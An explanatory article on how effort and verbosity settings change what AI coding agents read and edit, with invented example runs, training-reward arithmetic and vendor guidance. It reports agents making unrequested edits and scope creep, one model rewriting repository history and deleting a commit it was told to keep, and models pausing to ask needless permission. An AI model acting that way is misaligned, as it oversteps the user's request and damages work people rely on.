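# How reasoning-effort and verbosity settings change what AI agents explore and edit

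## Effort settings, verbosity settings and how breadth is measured

Companies that sell access to large language models often let developers choose how much work the model puts into a request. Anthropic calls this setting "effort" for its Claude models, and OpenAI calls it "reasoning effort" for its GPT models. The setting matters most for agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools, such as a file reader or a web search, and read the results until they produce a final reply. At a higher setting, an agent might think for longer, open more files, run more tests, or rewrite code that nobody asked it to touch. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but they differ in how much they add to the bill and to the work of reviewing the result.

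### The agent loop

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces of text that each correspond to a number in a fixed vocabulary, and produces its output one token at a time. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a model to work on a codebase. Codex assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for an action such as running a command that prints a file. Codex carries out the tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

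The harness is the software that does the assembling, executing and appending. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's own coding harness, divides the loop into gathering context, acting and verifying. In its example, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Only one of these six steps changes the code. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with every tool call and its result, and researchers who study agent behaviour mostly count things in trajectories.

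### What an effort setting controls

In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Lydia Hallie (2026), who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, divides an agent's output tokens into thinking, tool calls and text for the user. She explains that the same loop produces all three at the same price per token. An effort setting can therefore affect more than thinking, since a model can use fewer tokens by thinking less, writing less or calling fewer tools. The effort level is sent with the request as an input, and the model responds to it because its developer trained it to behave differently at each level.

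Anthropic's *Effort* lists five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, effort levels for GPT-6.1 Sol range from low to max, with medium as the default, and some other models in the family also accept "none".

Effort level names do not stand for a fixed amount of work. Anthropic warns that the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produce different amounts of thinking from the same levels on Claude Sonnet 5. The default level also changes from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so a developer who switches without setting effort may lower it without noticing. Comparing two models "at high", or both at their defaults, therefore mixes differences between the models with differences in effort. An effort sweep avoids this by running the same tasks at several levels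 on the same model and harness.

Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* similarly says that the model spends fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at any level. An effort level changes the agent's typical behavior but doesn't set a quota of files, tool calls or tokens.

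A token limit does set a quota. Anthropic's max_tokens and OpenAI's max_output_tokens each cut off a response that reaches the limit. OpenAI cautions that this can happen during the reasoning, before any visible text, and that the developer still pays for the tokens. The trajectory of a run that hits the limit may therefore look narrow for a reason unrelated to effort. Effort settings and token limits can also work together. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, where the developer picks a trained effort mode and can add an outside budget. When the reasoning reaches that budget, the client software ends it and the model moves on to its answer.

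Choosing a different model, unlike changing a setting, changes the weights (the numbers fixed in training that store what the model learned) and the price of each token. As a rule of thumb, Hallie suggests a more capable model if the agent had the context it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, and higher effort if it skipped a file or never ran the tests. Raschka points out that a smaller model at high effort sometimes reaches the benchmark score of a larger one at low effort. Equal scores don't show whether the two models read the same files or made edits of the same size.

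Verbosity is the length of the written output. OpenAI provides a separate parameter for it with the values low, medium (the default) and high, which "influences detail level but not hard limits". OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the parameter as a hint and suggests low for terse interfaces and high for audits, teaching and hand-offs. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends asking for shorter replies in the prompt, because the effort setting barely changes their length.

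Bolin notes that a coding agent's primary output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. The length of the agent's reply is a poor guide to how much it did, since a two-sentence message can follow edits to a dozen files.

### One request, three runs

Suppose an invoice shows the month before the day, and a user asks an agent to correct the format in one file so that the day comes first. The correct fix changes one line. The three invented runs below all end with the invoice showing the date in the right format.

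Run A opens the invoice file and its test file, changes the line and runs the tests. Run B opens nine files, including the shared date functions, the page templates and two other places that print dates, then changes the same line and runs the same tests. Run C opens the same two files as Run A and corrects the line, but also renames variables, adds input checks and introduces a time-zone option, changing forty lines in all. For simplicity, this example assumes that each file takes one tool call to read and that each run makes all its changes in a single edit call.

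| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Distinct files read | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Lines changed | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Changed lines the request did not need | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Edits as a share of tool calls | 25% | 9% | 25% |

Run B has the greatest exploration breadth, meaning the number of different files, pages or sources that an agent looks at. It costs more and takes longer, but it delivers exactly the same change as Run A, without overreaching. Run C overreaches without exploring at all. Its edit size, the amount it changes, is forty times that of the other runs, and its edit scope, how far the changes extend past what the request asked for or required, is also wider. Counting only tool calls or files read would not distinguish Run C from Run A.

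A higher effort or verbosity setting could therefore change three things: how many actions an agent takes, how widely it reads, and how far its changes go beyond the request. Each needs to be measured separately. An agent can double its tool calls by rerunning the same test, without reading or editing any more widely, and it can read nine files and still change one line. Wider reading could even keep edits small, since an agent that has found an existing date function has less reason to write its own. It could also lead to more edits, since each extra file may contain something else to tidy up. Finding out which happens requires measuring the edits themselves.

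### Measuring how widely an agent reads

Tool calls are the easiest to count, though researchers still have to choose which ones to include. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 trajectories from coding tasks. They count every attempted call except the final submission, including malformed and rejected calls. A rule-based program sorts the calls into types such as searching, reading, editing and testing. On a sample of 500 calls, its main type matched the one assigned by a panel of six language models 82.4% of the time.

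Read actions, the tool calls that search for, list or open files, are a natural but misleading measure of breadth. An agent that opens the same file nine times performs nine read actions but sees only one file. Agents also differ in how much they read per action. On one task that both agents solved in all five attempts, Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 5 averaged 25.4 exploring and reading actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.6. Opus made many small, tightly limited queries, while Sol, in the run they excerpt, requested up to 800 lines of a file with a single command. It is therefore unclear from these averages which agent saw more of the code.

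The number of distinct files is a closer measure of breadth. *RepoMirage* (2026) counts a file as accessed only if the agent has seen some of its contents, and counts repeated reads of the same file once. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) also counts files that the agent only searched or listed, so listing a folder of forty files can add forty to its count but adds nothing under *RepoMirage*'s rule. The second paper also reports distinct lines viewed, which helps distinguish a glance at the top of a file from a full reading.

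Even the strict count can miss files. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) treats its totals as lower bounds, because a tool may read files internally and the trajectory may hold only part of a long result. The counts can also be so small that a single file matters. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), agents running on the older Claude 3.5 accessed the widest range of files, averaging 2.41 per task.

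### Measuring how much an agent changes

Researchers measure edit size in lines, characters, tokens or files. Lines are the most familiar unit but a crude one, because reformatting a function can change every line without changing what the code does. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) strip out comments and formatting and compare the code token by token. They planted small bugs in working functions, so they knew the smallest correct fix in advance and could count anything larger as an excess edit. In one case, similar to Run C, the bug needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted sixty. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

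Outside such constructed tasks, the smallest fix isn't known, so the size of a change is much harder to interpret. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) compared agents' changes with human developers' changes for the same problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python coding tasks. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Goel and colleagues then undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests to see whether any failed. By that check, on average 88.7% of the agents' blocks were necessary, against 86.4% of the developers'. Much of the agents' extra code was tests, which a reviewer may or may not want. However, the check counts a block that no test covers as unnecessary, even if the user needs it.

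The human fix is also an imperfect standard. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) treats it as a point of comparison, not as the right size for a change, since extra files may hold necessary integration work. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), two language models judged why some successful agent changes were longer than the human ones. They found wordy code in about 60% of these changes and scope creep in 50 to 65%. The two causes often occur together, but only scope creep is overreach, because wordy code can still do exactly what the user asked for.

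Measuring edit scope directly requires a statement of what the task called for. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a pilot study, lists the expected changes for each task and records which ones the agent made, which it left out, what it added, and whether it touched protected files. Two standard scores can be calculated from these records. Precision is the share of the agent's changes that belonged to the task, so overreach lowers it. Recall is the share of the expected changes that the agent made, so underreach, or doing less than requested, lowers it. An agent can overreach and underreach in the same run, for instance by restyling a function unasked and failing to update the file that calls it.

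An agent can also overreach by reading files, if the request limits what it may read. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives agents separate scores for creating, updating and deleting files without being asked, and for needlessly inspecting files outside a set list. Run B would fail the reading test if the user had asked the agent to look only at the invoice file. Without such a limit, the nine files it read count as exploration.

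### Counts and shares

Studies of agent behaviour report some results as counts and others as shares of all actions, and the two can move in opposite directions. Runs A and B each make one edit, which is a quarter of Run A's tool calls but an eleventh of Run B's. The edit share is less than half as large in Run B because the extra reading adds to its total tool calls.

An agent can make more edits at higher effort even as edits become a smaller share of its actions. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at several effort levels on 110 tasks. Between low and xhigh, the average number of edit events rose from 5.4 to 8.3 per run, while the share of actions that were edits fell from 19.9% to 15.4%. The share fell because edit events grew by about 55% while total actions grew by about 74%, from 31.3 to 54.4. The shares don't exactly match the raw counts because they leave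 out calls that did not execute or that the program could not classify.

At higher effort, the agent edits more often, but edits make up a smaller share of its work because its other work increases proportionally more. The share alone could be misread as reluctance to edit. Neither the count nor the share measures the size of the final change, because several edit events may rewrite the same line, and one event can add many lines, as in Run C, where a single edit added thirty-nine lines that nobody requested.

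## How training ties an effort level to an agent's behaviour

An effort level can be as simple as a few words in the prompt. For gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download, the developer writes a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the models to support three levels, and they reason at greater average length as the level rises. The phrase has this effect only because of that training. Raschka points out that a similar instruction from the Chinese company DeepSeek would not work the same way on a model without the matching training.

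The larger gpt-oss model solved 47.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at low effort, 52.6% at medium and 62.4% at high. OpenAI has not published the training details behind these levels, and Hallie gives none for Claude. Developers of several other downloadable models have disclosed more.

### Examples and rewards

Developers can teach a model effort labels through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. They pair "low" with examples of short reasoning and "high" with examples of long reasoning. NVIDIA used this method for the medium-effort mode of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Raschka reports that the examples came from gpt-oss-120b running at medium effort, so Nemotron's "medium" partly copies that of gpt-oss-120b.

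The other way is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. To teach the model what an effort label means, the developer makes the score depend on the label, usually by deducting points for the tokens used.

Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point, and training deducts 0.04 points per thousand tokens when the prompt contains "low" and 0.004 when it contains "high" (both deductions are invented). Two attempts pass the tests, one using 2,000 tokens and the other 8,000. They score 0.92 and 0.68 under "low", and 0.992 and 0.968 under "high". Training therefore favours the shorter attempt ten times as strongly under "low". After enough tasks, the word "low" alone makes long attempts less likely, without any need to count tokens when a customer uses the finished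 model.

The result of training depends heavily on the size of the length penalty. *e1* (2025), a study of effort control, compares two penalties, one ten times the other. With the smaller penalty, changing the effort value did not change the number of tokens or the accuracy. The larger penalty gave the effort value some control, but the model then wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens on every dataset.

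### Recipes that developers have disclosed

Alibaba's Qwen3 has an on-off switch for reasoning. In Raschka's account, the model learned it from a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. Qwen3 also accepts a limit on thinking, which software enforces much as it does the outside budget on Nemotron 3 Ultra. The model's ability to work from half-finished reasoning emerged from training on the mixture, although Alibaba did not train it to do so. Because the limit applies to thinking, it does not directly cap the number of files an agent opens.

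*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for three effort modes, Non-think, Think High and Think Max. Each mode had its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists, including experts in particular subjects, into one model by on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model writes its own attempts, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists.

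Think Max also adds an instruction to the system prompt that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to resolve the root cause of a problem and test its logic against edge cases. The instruction is about reasoning, but it could plausibly lead a coding agent to write code for edge cases that the user never raised. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company controls effort with an exponential token penalty, and the penalty per token shrinks as effort rises.

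According to *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI trained its model at several effort levels on general, agentic and coding tasks. Raschka writes that Moonshot first estimated a token budget for each training problem. It trained a max-effort specialist with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to train high-effort and low-effort specialists. It did this for each of three areas (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) and distilled the nine specialists into one model.

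For simple tasks with checkable answers, Moonshot gave a correct response a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, but any response over the budget got −1. If an attempt has an even chance of running over, its expected reward is at most 0, so giving a short wrong answer would be at least as good. Moonshot used a different reward for agentic tasks, so this may not apply to an agent deciding whether to open another file.

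Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, takes an effort number between 0 and 1 instead of a named level. During reinforcement learning, the system message contained this number, and each token carried a larger penalty when the number was lower. Thinking Machines Lab has not published the exact formula.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training method in which the effort setting limits how long each attempt may run. An attempt that reaches the limit ends without any reward for correctness. A length penalty also favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, this training widened the range of effort levels over which extra computation improved the results.

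### When one more file is worth reading

Most of these recipes put a price on tokens, and a simple formula captures the idea:

reward = S − λ(e) × T

Here S is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, T is the number of tokens it generates, and λ(e) is the price per token at effort level e, which falls as effort rises. Suppose that reading one more file takes c tokens and raises the chance of success by Δp. The read increases the expected reward only when

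Δp > λ(e) × c

Suppose the two invented token penalties from above apply and each read uses 500 tokens, split between the tool call and thinking about the result. Each read is then penalised by 0.02 at low effort, equivalent to 2 percentage points of success, and by 0.002 at high effort, or 0.2 points. Suppose also that the agent would succeed half the time without reading anything, that the first file adds 24 points, and that each further file adds half as much as the one before.

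| File read | Added chance of success | Worth reading at low effort? | Worth reading at high effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 points | Yes | Yes |
| 4th | 3 points | Yes | Yes |
| 5th | 1.5 points | No | Yes |
| 7th | 0.38 points | No | Yes |
| 8th | 0.19 points | No | No |

The best policy is to read four files at low effort and seven at high effort. The penalty per token is ten times smaller at high effort, yet the agent reads less than twice as much, and its chance of success rises only from 95% to 97.6%. The gap between levels would be larger if the relevant code were scattered over many files, because the gain from each read would shrink more slowly. There would be no gap if the first file contained everything the agent needed.

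A real agent follows habits that worked well on average in training, rather than calculating any of this. At high effort, it may open seven files on a task that needs only one, because the extra reading helped on other tasks.

The formula predicts fewer reads at low effort, but not always less exploration. Higher effort also lowers the penalty for rereading a file or rerunning a test, so some of the extra calls may be repeats. The size of each read matters too, because file contents reach the model as input. If the penalty covers only the tokens that the model generates, printing a thousand lines adds no more penalty than printing ten, which gives an agent at low effort a reason to make fewer but larger reads. It could then see as much code as an agent at high effort with half as many tool calls.

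### What the token price leaves out

The formula does not include whether the user asked for a change. In Run C, the invented example in which an agent fixed a date format and also changed thirty-nine other lines, the agent would lose reward for those lines only because of the tokens it took to write them. If they took 500 tokens, the penalty would be 0.02 at low effort and 0.002 at high effort, the same as for a file read.

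Higher effort therefore reduces the token penalty for unrequested edits, but it does the same for requested ones. Whether an agent learns to make unrequested edits depends on what the training tasks rewarded. If hidden tests checked unusual inputs, adding unrequested input checks could raise the chance of passing by more than 0.2 points, and the habit would increase the agent's net reward at high effort. If the tests covered only the requested fix, the extra code could break something without any gain. A high token penalty can also lead an agent to do less than the task requires. For example, after renaming a function, it may skip some of the files that call it if the tests don't check them.

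To discourage overreach directly, the reward needs another term, such as a penalty for each unrequested line. Tests can provide a penalty if they fail when the agent damages something it should have left alone. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an evaluation in which the agent had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit (a saved version of the code) that the checker required it to preserve, so it failed a task it had passed at lower effort. If used in training, the same check would lower the reward for removing the commit.

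For tasks without an automatic check, DeepSeek trained its V4 models with a language model that scores attempts against a rubric. A rubric that penalises unrelated changes would narrow an agent's edits, and one that rewards thoroughness could widen them. Developers can also train explicitly for small edits. None of the length penalties and budgets that these companies describe depends on which lines the agent changed, so the training recipes alone give little reason to expect higher effort to widen or narrow edits.

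### Thinking in place of acting

So far, less effort has meant fewer actions. The same formula can also predict that less effort will mean more actions, because an agent can often learn the same thing by thinking or by trying.

Suppose an agent can try to fix a bug in two ways. It can reason for 3,000 tokens to find the cause and then make one edit, or it can try four quick fixes and run the tests after each, using 400 tokens in all. Careful reasoning is 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, a gain of 0.05. At low effort, the penalty for its extra tokens is 0.104, so trial and error is the better choice. At high effort, the penalty is only 0.0104, so reasoning is better. The agent therefore makes more edits and runs more tests at low effort than at high effort. If it also doesn't undo a failed attempt, its final change will be larger too.

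A penalty on reasoning tokens alone would strengthen this effect, since it wouldn't apply to tool calls. Turning reasoning off is the extreme case. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort.

Early research on software agents focused more on the problem of too much thinking. In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Cuadron, Li and colleagues studied 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, including OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models. They described a "reasoning-action dilemma", in which an agent either acts and gets feedback or reasons about what would probably happen. They defined "overthinking" as relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback, regardless of how many tokens the agent uses.

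The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the fix had worked. It looked for agents that planned at length without acting, issued several dependent actions without waiting for results, or stopped because they had predicted an outcome instead of checking it. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores tended to solve fewer tasks. These results fit the idea that thinking can take the place of acting, but the two groups of models differed in many ways besides how long they reasoned.

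The comparison within o1 showed the opposite pattern. The agent relied slightly more on untested predictions at low effort, with an average score of 2.77, than at high effort, with 2.43. Cuadron and colleagues put the gap at 35% and call it statistically significant, but the averages differ by only 14%, and individual scores varied widely at both levels. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, so the scores could reflect only its visible actions.

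How o1 called its tools mattered more than its effort level. When Cuadron and colleagues let o1 at high effort use its built-in tool-call format instead of writing its actions as text, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and the share of tasks it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained models on long sequences of tool calls, but it shows that a harness can produce behaviour that looks like an effect of reasoning.

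Cuadron and colleagues also compared costs, using the text format. High effort solved 29.1% of the tasks for $1,400, and low effort solved 21.0% for $400. Running each task twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% for $800.

### The same label on different models

Effort labels don't carry over between models, because each developer chooses its own token penalties, budgets and training tasks. "High" is the top level on gpt-oss, the middle level on Kimi K3, and the lowest level at which GLM-5.2 reasons. Moonshot AI's *use reasoning effort* lists Kimi K3's levels as low, high and max, with max as the default.

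The gap between effort levels also varies by model. Sun and colleagues compared costs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, using the tasks that each model solved at every level. Moving from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 2.51 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.04 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Averages across models can hide these differences. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) analyses effort separately, but elsewhere it pools each model's results over the effort settings that model offers: three levels for gpt-oss, high and max for DeepSeek V4, and 0.70 and 0.99 for Inkling.

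Even within a single model, an effort label may mean different amounts of work for different kinds of task. Moonshot trained separate low-effort specialists for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, so "low" on Kimi K3 could limit a coding agent more or less than other agents. A higher level also doesn't guarantee a better result. On a benchmark of simulated airline customer service, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 32.0% at low effort, 42.6% at medium and 38.0% at high.

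## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say effort changes

The companies that train these models know how they designed the rewards, and they can see internal test results and a great deal of customer use. Outside researchers see little of this. The companies' developer guides therefore make claims about reading and editing that nobody could work out from the published training recipes, but the guides rarely give the measurements behind those claims.

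Most of the guides are meant to help customers fix problems. Typically, the company warns that a model "can" do too much of something, then offers a few sentences to paste into the prompt. Such a warning would be accurate whether the behaviour occurred in one run in five or one in five hundred, so it is better evidence that the behaviour occurs than of how often it does.

The companies often recommend lower effort, even though they charge by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to try low and medium again before moving up, because GPT-5.5 reasons more efficiently than GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends using low and medium "liberally" wherever quality holds.

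### Tool calls and reading

Anthropic says that Claude models in general tend to make fewer tool calls at lower effort, combining several operations into one, and might make more at higher effort. This applies even with thinking turned off. An agent that combines its reads can see just as much code with fewer calls.

Hallie makes the stronger claim that effort controls how many files Claude reads. She compares Opus at low effort to five minutes with an expert who gives the code a quick read, and Sonnet at high effort to an afternoon with a good generalist who reads everything. One of her diagrams shows a high-effort run using about seven times as many tokens as a low-effort run on the same prompt. She gives no file counts and labels her cost curves as illustrations.

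Hallie also explains how higher effort might lead to more reading. At higher effort, Claude often begins with a plan, which it revises as results come in. The effort level influences how broad and deep that plan is. If Claude planned to check three possible causes of a bug and the first turns out to be right, it will typically skip the other two, although higher effort makes it more likely to check them anyway. This suggests that effort affects reading most when early results leave room for doubt, and has little effect when the first file gives a clear answer. She says that higher effort generally doesn't inflate simple tasks.

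That last claim is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which says that at higher effort the model can gather context and deliberate beyond what a routine task needs. The two statements are compatible if the excess is uncommon, or if "routine" tasks are harder than "simple" ones, but a developer would expect different things from a one-line fix at xhigh depending on which statement they read.

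Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a similar tendency in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It says the model explores more at the start of a task than its predecessors, especially at higher effort, and sometimes pursues several lines of research without being asked. It recommends first removing prompt instructions that encourage thoroughness, such as telling the model to use a tool whenever in doubt, and then lowering the effort level if the problem continues. A developer who raises effort and keeps an old "be thorough" instruction may therefore get extra reading from both.

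Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* reports "substantially more tool usage" at high and xhigh effort in coding and search tasks. Anthropic also warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are more likely to skip a search at low effort.

Anthropic says Sonnet 5 is also less likely to use tools when thinking is off. But Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna made about four times as many model calls with reasoning off as at low effort. The two results concern different models, and a model call is not the same as a tool call. Still, they are a reason not to treat "thinking off" as simply the lowest effort setting.

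OpenAI made similar claims about GPT-5 in 2025. Its prompting guide says that lower effort reduces "exploration depth", and its troubleshooting guide connects effort with how eagerly the model calls tools. Greater depth could mean opening more files, following one chain of function calls further, or reading the same file more closely, and only the first of these is exploration breadth. Google's equivalent setting for Gemini 3 is a "thinking level", which Google describes as a control on how deeply the model reasons before it responds. That description doesn't predict how many files an agent will open.

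Models also differ in tool use for reasons unrelated to the effort setting. GPT-5.2 takes more tool actions in interactive work than GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*. In coding loops, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes makes one tool call per turn when it could make several at once, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic says that adding one sentence to the prompt addresses this. A study that counts turns could therefore record more activity for the same set of files if the harness's prompt lacks that sentence.

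### Testing and review

Hallie says that at higher effort, Claude runs more tests and double-checks more before it returns to the user. Anthropic says Fable 5 shows "excellent verification behavior" at higher effort. It also warns that Haiku 5.5, at the low setting, is more likely to skip a check or stop early when it is working from a long agent prompt.

In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 started subagents to review its own work in an agentic coding product at higher effort levels such as xhigh and max. Subagents are separate instances that each take on part of a job. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 did not do this on the same tasks. This is one of the few comparisons on matched tasks that Anthropic describes, but it compares two models, and Anthropic doesn't report what Fable 5.2 did on those tasks at low effort.

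Review by subagents makes breadth harder to measure. A reviewer has to reopen the changed files, which adds reads and cost but no new files. If a harness logs only the lead agent's calls, the review adds almost nothing to the count of reads. Anthropic notes that subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost.

The prompt also affects how much a model checks its work. Claude Opus 5 verifies its work without being told to, and Anthropic advises developers to delete instructions such as "include a final verification step" because they lead it to check too much. An experiment on effort and testing could therefore give quite different results depending on whether the system prompt contained such an instruction.

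### Does higher effort mean fewer check-ins?

Hallie says that at higher effort Claude gets further through a task before checking in with the user, while at lower effort it is more likely to ask for more context than to spend tokens finding it. A question to the user then replaces several file reads. Anthropic also recommends lower effort on Fable 5 to anyone who wants to work more quickly and interactively. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide similarly recommends raising effort if the model asks clarifying questions or hands back to the user too often.

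Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, an article about the company's agent for office work, appears to contradict this. According to the article, Fable 5 at higher effort plans more before it begins and "checks in more throughout its run". Yet in the same passage Anthropic recommends higher effort for projects that the user expects Claude to complete from start to finish.

The two accounts may refer to different measures. In a made-up example, a low-effort run takes 10 steps and checks in once, while a high-effort run takes 60 steps and checks in three times. The high-effort agent checks in more often in total, as in the Cowork article, but it also takes twice as many steps between check-ins, as Hallie says. A study would need to report both the total number of check-ins and the number of steps between them.

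"Checking in" is also ambiguous, because an agent may stop and wait for an answer or post a progress note and carry on working. Progress notes seem to follow a different pattern on Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, it writes fewer of them than Fable 5 during long stretches of tool calls, and the difference grows at higher effort and in longer chains of calls, so users may see the agent go quiet for minutes. Some of this silence comes from the software around the model, which returns the notes empty unless the developer requests them. In its general description of effort, however, Anthropic says that Claude at higher effort might explain its plan before acting and give a detailed summary of its changes afterwards.

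Prompts may matter more than effort in determining when a model stops to ask the user. Fable 5.1 sometimes asks permission for a step that the original request already covered. Anthropic's main remedy is an instruction that opens by telling the model the user isn't watching, and Anthropic says this opening sentence produces much of the effect. The instruction may also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. OpenAI similarly advises developers using GPT-5.5 for coding to specify when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

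### How far the edits go

The training recipes gave little reason to expect effort to widen or narrow an agent's edits. Anthropic nevertheless connects the two for several models.

Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, particularly at low and medium. At lower levels, it limits its work to what the user asked for. Anthropic gives the same guidance for Opus 4.8 and says nearly the same of Sonnet 5 at low and medium.

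Anthropic's statement compares Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, so it may mean only that the newer model does less than the older one did at the same effort level. It doesn't show that Opus 4.7 adds unrequested changes at xhigh. "Work" could also cover more than edits. Anthropic describes the restraint on Sonnet 5 as good for latency and cost, which would be just as true if the model skipped extra file reads or test runs and edited exactly the same lines.

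The warning about Fable 5 is harder to read that way because it concerns edits, specifically edits beyond what the task requires. Anthropic provides an instruction to prevent "unrequested tidying or refactoring at higher effort", where refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. The instruction tells the model not to clean up the code around a bug fix, create helper functions for one-off operations, or add error handling for situations that cannot occur. Run C, the invented agent that changed forty lines to correct a date, would have violated most of this instruction.

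Anthropic does not say how often Fable 5 does this extra tidying at high effort, or how much less often it does so at low effort. It presents the instruction as the remedy and does not tell developers to lower the effort. That would make sense if lowering it would also reduce verification and reasoning that developers want to keep.

Anthropic says that higher effort might also produce more comprehensive code comments, and warns that Fable 5 may write comments that merely describe the next line, especially at higher effort. Reviewers have to read these comments, and they add to any count of changed lines. But a measure that removes comments before comparing code, like the one Zhu, Lim and Kan use, would miss them.

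For several models, Anthropic describes overreach without mentioning effort:

- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested, according to Anthropic.
- Claude Opus 5 can add steps to a task or apply its own judgment about what the task should be, according to Anthropic.
- When asked for an open-ended feature, Claude Fable 5.1 might fix nearby code, extend behaviour that the task didn't mention, or commit more test files than the change warrants, according to Anthropic.

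This could mean that the behaviour is much the same at every effort level, or that Anthropic never compared the levels. Anthropic links Opus 4.6's heavy exploration to higher effort, but discusses its overengineering separately and recommends only a prompt for it. This suggests that effort may affect the exploration but not the overengineering. If so, lowering effort on that model would reduce how much it reads but not how many extra abstractions it adds.

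Anthropic comes closest to publishing a result with Fable 5.1. It instructs the model to report any other bugs it notices as follow-ups, and to commit tests only where the task or the repository calls for them. According to Anthropic, this instruction greatly reduces unrequested changes and extra tests without measurably affecting how often the model succeeds. Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't say whether the reduction varies with effort level. Still, the claim suggests that most of the extras were not needed for success. The instruction restricts what the agent changes but not what it reads, which an effort setting cannot do.

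Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to rewrite a whole file to make a small change, although the resulting file is usually the same as a targeted edit would produce. Measuring edits by the tokens in its edit calls could therefore make a small change look large, while comparing the files before and after would show its actual size.

### When low effort leaves work undone

An agent that does only what the user asked may still do less than the user wanted. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as interpreting prompts literally, particularly at lower effort. It doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another, so a user who wants the same formatting in every section has to say so. In the invoice example, a literal agent would correct the date in the file the user named and leave the matching receipt template alone, which is too little only if the user wanted both corrected.

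Anthropic's other advice about low effort suggests that some omissions are simply failures. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic recommends low effort for short, scoped tasks, with an explicit checklist if the task has several sections. Hallie says that abandoning a refactor partway through is a sign that effort was set too low. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic recommends high effort when instructions must be followed strictly.

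That last recommendation is compatible with the claim that Sonnet 5 is more literal at lower effort, because an agent can add nothing to a list of ten instructions and still miss one. Lower effort might therefore lead to fewer unrequested changes (higher precision) but more omissions (lower recall). A study that counted only unrequested changes would then make low effort look better than it is.

### Claims to test

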